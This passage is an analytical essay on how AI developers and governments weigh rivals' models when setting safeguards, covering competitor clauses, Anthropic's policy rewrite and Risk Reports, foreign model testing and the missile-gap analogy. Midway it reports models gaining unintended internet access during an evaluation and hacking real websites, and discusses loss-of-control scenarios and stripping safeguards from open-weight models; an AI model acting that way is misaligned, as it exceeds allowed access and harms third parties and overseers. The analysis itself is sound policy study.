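The argument is most convincing for protection against theft, because stopping attackers from stealing a model achieves little if they can download an equally capable one for free. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI appears to permit this comparison for security measures when the other model is open. Williams and colleagues think it is less clear whether the code permits it for safety measures, such as filters.

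### Checking the rival's model

A company that cites a rival's model to justify lowering its own safeguards has to show that the rival's model has the dangerous capability, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that the change would not meaningfully increase the total risk. According to Williams and colleagues, the companies' frameworks do not explain how they would establish any of this.

A model's capabilities are hard to judge, even for the company that built it. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger protections, it had not yet determined whether the model had definitely crossed the threshold that required them. By August 2026, judging capabilities had become harder. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".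 To judge a competitor's model, a company may have to rely on published test results and press releases, which can be incomplete or exaggerated.

A rival's safeguards are even harder to assess, because companies keep some of them secret and a model's behaviour doesn't reveal everything its developer has done to protect it. Two companies may also use different methods that work equally well. Williams and colleagues add that companies appear to have no rigorous way to measure how well their own safeguards work, let alone a rival's.

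If a company is 80% sure of each of the three points, and the chances of being wrong are independent, it has only about a 51% chance of being right about all of them. The mistakes that matter are overestimating the rival's capability and underestimating its safeguards. Both make it look safe to relax, and a company that is losing customers has little incentive to look for either.

Open-weight models are much easier to assess than a competitor's private system, because anyone can download one, test it, and find out how easily its refusals can be removed. A company that compares itself only with open-weight models therefore has much better evidence than one that relies on what it has heard about private systems. It still has to show that the total risk would stay about the same.

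### When another unprotected model adds little risk

For misuse, Williams and colleagues say three conditions would have to hold. Attackers must know about the rival's unprotected model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing by using both models together.

They consider the first two questionable. A criminal may use the best-known model without realising that a more obscure one would help more. Running an open-weight model may also take computing equipment and technical skill that a chatbot subscription does not. If only 70% of the attackers in our example know about Cedar's model and can run it, its release raises the risk from 2% to 7.6%, not 10%. If Alder then drops its safeguards and everyone can use its model, the risk rises to at least 10%. Alder would have added at least 2.4 percentage points, nearly five times its estimate.

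They think the third condition is unlikely to hold because models have different strengths. One might be better at finding a flaw in a program and another at writing the code to exploit it.

No data accompany these judgements, and I expect the answer to vary with the attacker. A well-funded group capable of causing a catastrophe could probably find and run the alternative. An amateur might not, but amateurs gain the most from a helpful model.

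### Harms that add up

The argument for relaxing protections is much weaker for accidents. Williams and colleagues give examples of models that offer bad health advice, worsen a user's mental illness or assist a suicide attempt. The amount of harm depends on how many people use a poorly protected model. If Alder has 100 million users and weakens its protections, it exposes all of them, and it doesn't help them that Cedar's users were already exposed.

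Williams and colleagues suggest that if one risky model has a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, a second could double that probability. The combined risk would be less than double if both models shared a flaw. Williams and colleagues also worry that several escaped systems might exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour, though this is speculative.

OpenAI's clause covers every category of capability it tracks, with no exception for loss of control. In principle, the condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase should stop OpenAI from relaxing its requirements for loss of control. But that depends on OpenAI recognising that a rival's carelessness is a much better reason to relax requirements for some risks than for others.

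### How small increases accumulate

Total risk could rise even if every company measured marginal risk perfectly. Suppose companies treat an increase of half a percentage point as too small to matter, and ten of them relax their safeguards one after another. If each adds half a point to the risk that already includes the earlier changes, total risk rises by 5 points, even though every company's own increase was within the accepted limit.

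Williams and colleagues compare developers whose standards slip gradually to a frog that doesn't notice the water getting hotter. The Frontier Model Forum has called this gradual decline "risk creep". Standards could also fall suddenly if one company abandons a safeguard and several competitors cite that as their reason for doing the same.

A fixed baseline would make the gradual version easier to notice, because the tenth company would have to compare the world with how it was before the first company relaxed. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) uses something like this in its current threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model could replace experts whom a weapons programme would otherwise need to recruit. The policy gives a world with only the best models of 2023 as an example of "otherwise", so a competitor's release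 in 2026 doesn't change the comparison.

### What the companies promise in return

OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival limits how far standards can fall. If Alder and Birch both make this promise and Cedar has the weakest safeguards, neither can sink to Cedar's level, but both can come very close to it. If Cedar has almost no safeguards, the promise requires almost none from Alder and Birch either.

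Public acknowledgement gives governments and customers a chance to object. It also gives competitors the evidence of weaker safeguards that they need to use their own clauses. Anthropic's promise to lobby the US government addressed the cause of the problem, because a regulator could require every American developer to keep its safeguards, but it offered no protection in the meantime.

The courts may provide another check. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who worked at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would still hold each of them liable. An AI company that had recognised a danger, protected against it and then dropped the protection because of a competitor would also struggle to claim that the harm was unforeseeable.

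### Anthropic's 2026 rewrite

Anthropic's competitor clause was originally an exception to a stricter rule. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced that commitment with two sets of measures: those it plans to take whatever its competitors do, and those it recommends for the whole industry but does not promise to carry out alone.

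The gap between what Anthropic recommends for the industry and what it plans to do itself is largest for AI that could do the work of its entire research staff. It recommends that a developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a group backed by a leading state or the developer's own employees up to the chief executive, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the model. Anthropic might still be unable to make that argument after carrying out its own plan, which is to run ambitious security research projects, keep central records of its AI development and search them for problems, test its models for dangerous tendencies, and become better than its paid outside testers at finding weaknesses in its filters.

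Anthropic has promised to maintain its existing protections for the lower threshold, which covers AI that helps people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. It also expects to meet its recommendation to the industry for that threshold.

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the change. First, its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND found that protection against the most capable state hackers was not currently possible and would probably need help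 from national security agencies. The company could have defined its future safeguards to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

These reasons rest on a collective-action argument, which holds that developers acting alone can't achieve what they could together. If one developer paused to build safeguards while the others continued without safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace of development. The developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier, and the world might end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

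### How strong is the collective-action argument?

Anthropic is clearly right that one company can't control the total risk. But a pause would make things worse only if the other developers would carry on, their safeguards are weaker than Anthropic's, and Anthropic's work at the frontier prevents more harm than its own models and their effects on competitors cause.

There is some evidence against the first of these. Anthropic reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its original policy. OpenAI also restricted the release of GPT-5.5-Cyber soon after Anthropic did the same with Mythos Preview, which may be another example of caution spreading. But a company gives up little by publishing a framework, and not much by limiting one specialised model, so we can't infer from either whether competitors would follow a company that stopped training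 its best models for six months.

The argument also assumes that competitors' progress would happen anyway. In version 3.4, Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis in terms of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems", but Anthropic may be able to avoid some of those risks. Its February *Risk Report* lists ways its models could speed up other developers. Those developers might train their own systems on Claude's outputs (distillation), learn from leaked or visible technical ideas, or attract more investment because Anthropic has shown that there is money to be made. If Cedar's unprotected model arrives a year early because Cedar copied Alder's, and Alder then uses Cedar's model as its baseline, Alder leaves out a risk that it helped to create.

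Anthropic admits these effects are a meaningful caveat to its conclusions and says it isn't obvious whether speeding up AI increases or reduces overall risk. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the list should also include competitors pushing harder when they fall behind, and sees a large effect of this kind on OpenAI.

Another objection is that every developer can make the same argument. If Anthropic can't meet the strictest standards because OpenAI might not, OpenAI can say the same about Anthropic. Anthropic answers that outside bodies should decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. Until such bodies exist, the argument explains why no developer meets the standards but doesn't help any of them do so.

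The rewrite also changed what Anthropic has to prove. Under version 2.2, its stricter commitments applied unless it found a rival that was crossing a threshold without equivalent safeguards. Version 3.4 has no such clause, but one of its new commitments applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence that *every* competitor with a highly capable model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay its own work if necessary. (A separate commitment covers the case where Anthropic is well ahead.)

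With several rivals, this condition is hard to satisfy. If each of five rivals independently has an 80% chance of having a strong safety case, there is only a 33% chance that all five do, and Anthropic would still need evidence that they do. One careless company is enough to release all the others from a promise like this. Under a weaker commitment about individual rivals, if a competitor introduces a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

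The practical difference between the old and new policies may be smaller than it looks, because Anthropic could always rewrite the old one, as it did. It has also said that it may pause in circumstances the new policy doesn't cover. Still, the new policy drops a rule that Anthropic would have had to justify breaking.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic has replaced some of its firm commitments with a requirement to explain itself regularly. Under version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly available models, plus any internal models that could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports.

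The reports must cover at least four threat models: known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and AI that automates research in important fields. For each, Anthropic presents its evidence about the models' abilities and behaviour, describes its safeguards, and estimates the remaining risk. It then explains whether the benefits justify the overall risk. Cyberattacks are not one of the four, which thezvi finds odd. The omission is notable because Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release over its hacking ability.

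Anthropic promises to acknowledge significant absolute risks even if its own contribution is small. In its February reporting, however, "absolute risk" meant the risk that would exist if all AI developers had models and practices similar to Anthropic's. The actual total risk could be much higher because some developers have weaker safeguards.

Suppose Cedar, a rival of Alder, releases a capable model with no safeguards while nothing changes at Alder. The actual risk rises and Alder's marginal risk falls, but Alder's "absolute risk" in Anthropic's sense stays the same, because it is the risk there would be if all developers were like Alder. Someone who looked only at Alder's two measures would not see that the world had become more dangerous.

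Anthropic's policy requires it to publish a competitive landscape analysis if it concludes that systems like its own create a high level of risk across the industry and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing. The analysis must compare Anthropic's present and future models and safeguards with those of relevant competitors, and explain how the comparison affected Anthropic's assessment. The company must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

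Approval also becomes stricter when marginal risk plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. Normally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve a Risk Report and then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. In these cases, the board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report. The extra check is sensible because executives under pressure to release something can easily accept the argument that competitors would do it anyway.

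The timetable tracks a developer's own progress better than its rivals'. Anthropic must publish an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks, but a competitor's release doesn't trigger one. A report can describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, and the next may be six months away, so the latest published assessment could be about seven months out of date. In 2026, that was long enough for the leading companies to replace their best models more than once.

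### Has a Risk Report used the competitor analysis?

Neither of the first two Risk Reports appears to have relied on it. In February, Anthropic rated the risk from sabotage by its models and from known weapons as very low but not negligible, and the risk from automated research as very low. It rated the risk from new weapons as low with substantial uncertainty, in both marginal and absolute terms. The report has no competitive landscape analysis, and Anthropic didn't have to provide one with ratings this low.

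The August report, which covered the situation on 15 July, was less reassuring. According to thezvi, Anthropic rated the risks from misalignment, automated research and biological weapons as low. These ratings are also below the high industry-wide risk that would require the analysis, so the rules for justifying a dangerous model by pointing to competitors are still untested.

Whether they apply depends on how Anthropic rates its own risks, and outsiders have challenged those ratings. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed the February report's section on automated research with access to some unpublished material. METR concluded that the report did not adequately support its claim of very low risk. On the August report, thezvi accepted "low" for automated research but leaned towards "medium" for misalignment, and complained that nobody had strictly defined the difference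 between the ratings.

Anthropic's August estimates for new biological weapons are very uncertain. As thezvi describes them, Anthropic gave each potential attacker a 1% to 10% chance of making a serious attempt, each attempt a 1% to 10% chance of producing something much worse than Covid-19, and any resulting weapon a 5% to 20% chance of being used within a decade. Multiplying these gives a risk of 0.0005% to 0.2% per attacker. With about ten attackers, the total would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range in the report. The top of that range is 400 times the bottom. If a rival's unprotected model doubled the chance that an attempt succeeds, the risk would double, but the new range would overlap almost entirely with the old one.

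Developers can also change their thresholds. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its definition of dangerous assistance with new weapons, saying the new definition would track the threat more closely. In July it revised its threshold for automated research, saying this would settle problems that had come up in discussion. thezvi thinks the new research wording is fine but worries that the weapons wording now covers only whether AI can replace scarce experts. thezvi also predicts that when a model crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, its developer will change the threshold or find another way around it.

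Even so, the same review calls the August report a moderately positive development, mainly because Anthropic disclosed so many embarrassing mistakes. The report also revealed Model 2, an internal system that Anthropic had no plans to release and that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. On a test of diagnosing problems from Anthropic's past research, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A competitor that judged Anthropic by its public products would have underestimated it. Publishing such details helps rivals assess each other accurately, although it may also encourage them to hurry.

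The clearest case of a rival affecting Anthropic's estimates, though unrelated to marginal risk, began with serious failures at OpenAI that led to a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and, according to thezvi, found that its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times during an evaluation and hacked real websites in three incidents. When it released Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic said it had raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from very low to low because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

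A rival's accident prompted Anthropic to look for the same weakness in its own systems, and it found one. Companies that train and test their models in similar ways should expect this to happen again. News of a competitor's carelessness may lower a company's estimate of its marginal risk, but it can also be evidence that the company's own models are more dangerous than it thought.

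## How governments revise their estimates of several rivals

A government has to protect people from every model at once, so it needs to estimate their combined risk, whereas a company can treat its competitors' models as a baseline and estimate only what its own model adds. In the earlier example, a government would need to count the whole 8.5-point increase in risk from Alder's and Cedar's models, including the 7.5 points missing from both companies' estimates.

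Governments also have to consider more kinds of actor. A foreign developer may build dangerous systems in secret, or hand them to its country's spies and armed forces. Domestic developers are easier to inspect, but they can lose control of a system or release one too early. Ransomware gangs and other third parties can use any developer's models without building their own. Evidence about foreign developers often comes from intelligence agencies, evidence about domestic ones from testers and regulators, and evidence about criminals from the police and the companies that were attacked, so each office may see only part of it.

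It is easy to count an incident as evidence about the wrong rival. In the *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (2026), Tulsi Gabbard, the US Director of National Intelligence, told senators that "cyber actors" had used an AI tool in August 2025 to extort governments, health services and religious institutions. She named no country. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) described the operation as run by China. Anthropic had reported a very similar case that August, in which a criminal used Claude to extort at least 17 organisations. If Gabbard meant the same case, the attacker used an American model, and anyone who counted the attack as evidence about Chinese developers raised the wrong estimate.

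### Testing foreign models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, tests Chinese models and compares them with American ones. It began with DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and followed in November with Kimi K2 Thinking, from Beijing's Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) then estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models.

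To reduce many test results to one score, CAISI borrows a method from school examinations. It treats each model as a student and each task as an exam question, and assumes that

P(model solves task) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(δ − θ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of success. CAISI fitted these numbers to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, then rescaled them so that every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260. On a task that DeepSeek V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time. The eight months come from matching DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5, an older OpenAI model of similar ability.

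In DeepSeek's own results, V4 performed as well as American models that were only two months old. Much of the disagreement with CAISI's estimate comes from the choice of tests. V4 and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one mathematics competition, but on a private CAISI test of rewriting programs in a different programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more trustworthy than one from a company selling its own model.

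CAISI may have its own bias. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and points out that an independent index shows a steady gap between American and Chinese models, while CAISI's chart shows a widening one. Two months later, however, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that a new Chinese model matched American models released only six months earlier, or four months earlier for hacking. CAISI would have had little reason to publish that finding if it were determined to show that China was losing.

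CAISI responds to strong new Chinese models, sometimes very quickly, rather than working to a timetable. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published joint results on 23 July, while the weights were still private.

For the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), testers asked models to write code exploiting 41 known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. However, it finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards never stopped it from trying. The testers called the assessment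 preliminary because the simulated network had no defenders and K3's overall score came from a single benchmark.

These tests cover only what a developer has released or agreed to share. The security researcher Carlos Perez concludes in *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (The Cipher Brief, 2026) that the true gap could be smaller or larger than it looks because of China's private models.

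### Time for defenders to prepare

AISI has tracked AI models' hacking abilities since 2023 and tests leading models from any country. In the summer of 2026 it lowered its estimate of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones to 4–7 months, down from 6–10 months through most of 2025. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* based the new estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4. The range is wide partly because the lag varied between tests. DeepSeek V4 was about five months behind on short tasks but more than seven on a simulated network attack.

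AISI treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare, and doesn't suggest that Britain or its allies should widen it. Its main concern is misuse, so it also compared the cost of attacks. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4. A gang could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4 for the price of one with Opus 4.5, though each would get less far.

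American legislators reacted more strongly to similar evidence. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party declared that China's models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. They relied partly on an American developer's September report that the newest open-weight model from Z.ai, the maker of GLM-5.2, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview.

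Mythos Preview was then five months old, so the gap was well within the range AISI had already published. The more important difference was that anyone could download Z.ai's model and, according to the committees, remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees also cite public reports that someone used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model to break into several large South Korean banks that autumn.

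Z.ai had recognised some of the danger itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that in August the company delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The delay was short, but a threat model that assumes Chinese developers take no precautions would be wrong about Z.ai.

### The annual intelligence assessment

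US law requires the intelligence agencies to report on worldwide threats every year. The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, used information available by 14 March and focused on the following year. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, after that cutoff. The agencies can brief officials in secret at any time, but the public assessment won't reflect that summer's events until the 2027 edition.

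Defense One compared the 2026 edition with the previous two. AI was much more prominent, and the agencies now treated it as a force shaping many threats. They called China "the most capable competitor" and noted that armed forces had used AI in recent conflicts to help choose targets. But the new edition had almost nothing on election interference or disinformation, which had drawn much comment at the 2024 hearing. Defense One found no sign that the danger had passed, and linked the reduced coverage to the Trump administration's campaign against efforts to police misinformation. If that is right, the agencies changed their list of threats for political reasons.

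A threat left off an official list may also be left out of the plans based on that list, which is the missing-branch problem from the car-fault experiments on a national scale. In September the House Intelligence Committee warned that a "failure of imagination" about AI could lead to a disaster like the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to International Business Times' *Not Taking AI Seriously Could Lead To a Catastrophe* (2026).

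### International and European reassessments

Bengio and colleagues produce the International AI Safety Report every year with the backing of about 30 countries. They published two shorter updates in late 2025 because a yearly cycle was too slow for the field. The report combines evidence from many developers but doesn't rank countries. The 2026 edition notes, for example, that several companies had released models with extra safeguards because tests couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That pattern is hard to see from any one company's risk report.

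The European Union's code of practice leaves the estimates to the companies that sign it. They must review their safety frameworks at least once a year. For their most capable models, they must also send the EU's AI Office an updated risk assessment at least every six months, with some exceptions. They must update an assessment sooner if they have reason to think it no longer holds, for example because the model or its uses have changed or a serious incident has occurred.

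A competitor's release alone doesn't trigger a revised assessment, though the code mentions studying other models on the market as one way to gather evidence. The public sees at most summaries of these assessments, so outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has ever revised one because of a rival. The code covers only companies that agree to it. Meta refused, and the European Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included no major Chinese developer.

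### What China has published

Chinese standards and cybersecurity bodies published the *AI Safety Governance Framework* in September 2024 and version 2.0 a year later, citing rapid changes in the technology. The framework covers misuse of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and the possibility that people could lose control of AI. It describes types of risk and recommends responses, but does not estimate how likely each risk is or which developer might cause it.

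The 2024 version described foreign governments as a danger, warning that some countries were using export restrictions to disrupt the supply of chips and software. American officials regard the same restrictions as protection against China.

The closest public equivalent to a joint estimate comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. In July 2025 it tested Chinese and American models together for several severe risks and sorted the results into green, yellow and red zones, placing no model in the red zone. But the institute isn't a ministry, and its results don't show what Chinese leaders believe. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Chinese officials have warned of AI-driven threats to security and governance, but China's intelligence estimates of American developers are secret.

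### Who the assessments cover

| Assessment | Whose systems it covers | How often it changes | What prompts a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI evaluations | Chinese developers, with American models for comparison | No fixed schedule | A strong new Chinese model |
| AISI testing | Leading open and closed models from any country | Continually | A new model that may lead its class |
| ODNI threat assessment | Foreign states and armed or criminal groups | Yearly | The date, set by law |
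| International AI Safety Report | Developers in general | Yearly, with occasional updates | The date, or rapid technical change |
| EU code of practice | Each signatory's own models | Every six months for the most capable | Changes to the model or its use, incidents, new evidence |
| China's governance framework | Developers and users in general | Two versions in two years | Changes in the technology |

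None of these public documents combines the risks from several developers into one total. US intelligence agencies do this for missiles, which can be counted, but officials have no comparable unit for AI models. Gabbard told senators that Russia, China, North Korea, Iran and Pakistan were developing missiles that could reach the United States, and that the combined threat would grow from more than 3,000 missiles to more than 16,000 by 2035. She also described how far four of those governments were cooperating, but she named only China when she discussed AI.

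CAISI's charts group Chinese developers together, with one line for the best Chinese model at each moment and another for the best American one. The Chinese line doesn't show how often the leader changed. Moonshot had the best Chinese model in November 2025, and DeepSeek overtook it in April. Z.ai took the lead in June, Moonshot passed it on hacking tests in July, and by September Z.ai had the most capable open-weight model for hacking. The line measures the progress of China as a whole, but it doesn't show that losing any one of these companies would have moved it very little.

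Domestic developers appear in the charts mainly as the standard for China to reach, but CAISI's tests suggest they were also the larger source of dangerous capability. On the benchmark for exploiting software, Mythos Preview scored 57% and GLM-5.2 scored 21%. American companies also moved faster that summer. Kimi K3 was third in one ranking of the world's models in July. By mid-September, The Korea Times put it ninth, behind newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI that someone following only Chinese releases would have missed.

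The estimates also depend on one another. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of using distillation to extract abilities from American models. If much of China's progress comes from copying, as the House committees believe, each American advance also gives Chinese developers more to copy. The committees' first recommendation is to build an American alternative to China's cheap open-weight models. That would reduce dependence on China, but if Americans published the weights, criminals could download them just as easily.

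### A danger or a reason to hurry

American documents often treat China as both a danger and a competitor to beat. CAISI's work on Chinese models serves the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring a race for "global dominance". Gabbard called China the most capable competitor but also said humans must remain in control of AI. The House committees asked for both better sharing of threat information and the American alternative.

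These two views can lead to opposite decisions. If a Chinese model can help criminals attack hospitals, the government can respond by repairing software and warning the hospitals. Developing American models faster might help with repairs, but it could also give attackers another tool. Faster development helps more directly if the government fears that China will reach some decisive capability first. A document that reports only how far one country's AI is ahead of the other's doesn't make clear which outcome it concerns.

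Companies also advise officials on this choice. Chhabra (2025), Anthropic's head of national security and a former Biden White House official, told a Senate subcommittee in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the United States should keep as large a lead as possible and that chips were the most important factor the government could control. He cited a 2025 speech in which Xi Jinping told China's leaders to "face up to the gap" in AI and seize the initiative. Either side could cite this speech, since Xi was expressing ambition but also admitting that China was behind.

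### How Washington came to see a race

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that technology companies did much to create the US government's view of China. It reports that Sam Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that new rules could let Chinese companies get ahead. The day after President Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling him that America must win "the AI War".

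The argument that China was close behind served many purposes. Opponents of a Californian safety bill used it in 2024, and OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its advice on the AI Action Plan. Anthropic invoked China to support tighter controls on chip exports, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, argued that America would win by selling them. Because the companies agreed that there was a race but wanted nearly opposite responses to it, it is hard to blame them for any particular policy.

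Transformer also questions whether China is racing towards AGI. China's main AI plan focuses on spreading applications through the economy and doesn't mention AGI, and the government has made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power. Chan (2026), of the Brookings Institution, similarly told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology to boost many industries. Some Chinese chief executives do say they are pursuing AGI, but they have far less money than their American competitors.

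This is good evidence that companies repeated the story and benefited from it, but weaker evidence that they changed officials' minds, because officials had other reasons to worry, including China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Transformer acknowledges that some people involved sincerely believed what they said. It also discloses that its main funder, formerly called Open Philanthropy, supported several of the organisations it credits with shaping Biden's policy.

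The usual reply is that Chinese progress is real, regardless of who profits from talking about it. The code that Kimi K3 produced in government tests is evidence of that progress. According to Axios, the main dispute by June 2026 was over how quickly China was catching up. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months, close to CAISI's figures.

Both sides can be right, because one is mostly talking about intentions and the other about capabilities. China's intentions hardly matter to the risk of misuse, since a gang can download GLM-5.2 whether or not Beijing wants AGI. They matter a great deal when judging whether there is a race to dominate the world, but benchmarks don't measure them. Officials who revise their belief in such a race after each impressive Chinese model are treating good evidence of capabilities as if it were evidence of intentions.

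Even accurate measurements may not settle whether a country is far enough ahead to slow down. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead the United States would need before it could do so. None of them had a clear answer, though an informal round of questions can't show how common this is. Qian argues that their fear depends more on selective evidence of Chinese strength than on the measured gap. Without an agreed threshold, officials couldn't use a new estimate of the gap to determine whether it was large enough.

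### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies have overestimated a rival before. In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and in October it launched the first satellite. In December the agencies predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to ten prototype missiles ready for use by mid-1959. In August 1958 they judged that it could have 100 in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. These were estimates of what Soviet industry could produce if its leaders gave missiles priority, but in public debate they became forecasts of actual production. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

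The agencies lowered their estimates gradually. A February 1960 estimate gave 140 to 200 Soviet missiles by mid-1961, and one from June 1961 gave 50 to 100 launchers. The agencies also disagreed, often in line with their own interests. The US Air Force, which wanted many more missiles, gave the highest figures, while the Army and the Navy thought the Soviet Union had only a few.

American U-2 spy planes had found almost no missile bases, but they had photographed only part of the Soviet Union, so the missiles could have been elsewhere. In August 1960 the first successful Corona satellite brought back film of more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. Later satellites photographed most of the remaining places where missiles might be. Failing to find missiles was now much stronger evidence that they did not exist, because the cameras would probably have photographed any that did.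 In September 1961 US intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers and expected no marked increase in the following months. The true number was probably lower, perhaps as few as four.

The United States did not cut its missile plans to match the corrected estimate. In March 1961, before the correction, Kennedy had raised the planned number of Polaris missile submarines from 19 to 29 and doubled production capacity for Minuteman missiles. The country eventually built 41 of these submarines and deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Air Force had asked for many more, so the correction may have kept the total down. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal if it had had better information about Soviet plans.

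Soviet missiles were only one source of pressure. The Air Force and the Navy were competing for money and influence, members of Congress wanted a strong programme, and planners wanted enough missiles to survive an attack. Those other pressures remained when the estimate of Soviet missiles fell. This is one case with several causes, but it counts against expecting a government to relax as soon as it learns that its main rival is far behind.

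The American lead also prompted the Soviet Union to build missiles rapidly during the 1960s, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. American officials had corrected their earlier overestimates, but the strategist Albert Wohlstetter later showed that many of their forecasts from those years were too low.

Governments have no equivalent of the Corona photographs for AI. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI can't be counted as easily as planes or missiles. A satellite can find a large data centre but can't show what the model inside it can do, and CAISI can test a Chinese model only if it has access to it. Finding no superior model among those released is therefore more like the U-2's partial search than Corona's fuller one.

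### Planning against two nuclear rivals

For most of the nuclear age, American planners could concentrate on Moscow. In October 2023 the Strategic Posture Commission, a bipartisan panel created by Congress, concluded that the United States would soon face two nuclear equals, Russia and China. The Pentagon expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, roughly double its total in 2023.

The commission considered how the threats from China and Russia might affect each other, especially the danger that one would attack while American forces were fighting the other, or that both would attack together. It recommended that the United States plan to deter both countries at once and change the size or make-up of its nuclear force, or both. It also warned that the United States would have to rely more on nuclear weapons if it and its allies lacked enough conventional forces for two wars.

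Deterring a second rival doesn't necessarily require twice as many weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had argued a few months earlier that the United States did not need to outnumber its competitors combined to deter them. In his view, deterrence depends on whether enough American weapons would survive an attack to make attacking a terrible mistake. The dispute is partly about whether the same weapons can deter both countries, or using them against one would leave too few for the other.

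Deterrence is a poor guide to AI accidents because a threat of retaliation can't stop a company from losing control of its own system. It is easier to apply the commission's method of considering how rivals' actions depend on one another. The commission asked what China might do if the United States were fully occupied with Russia. Analysts could similarly ask what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would do if China's developers fell a year behind.

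## What race models say about numbers, gaps and information

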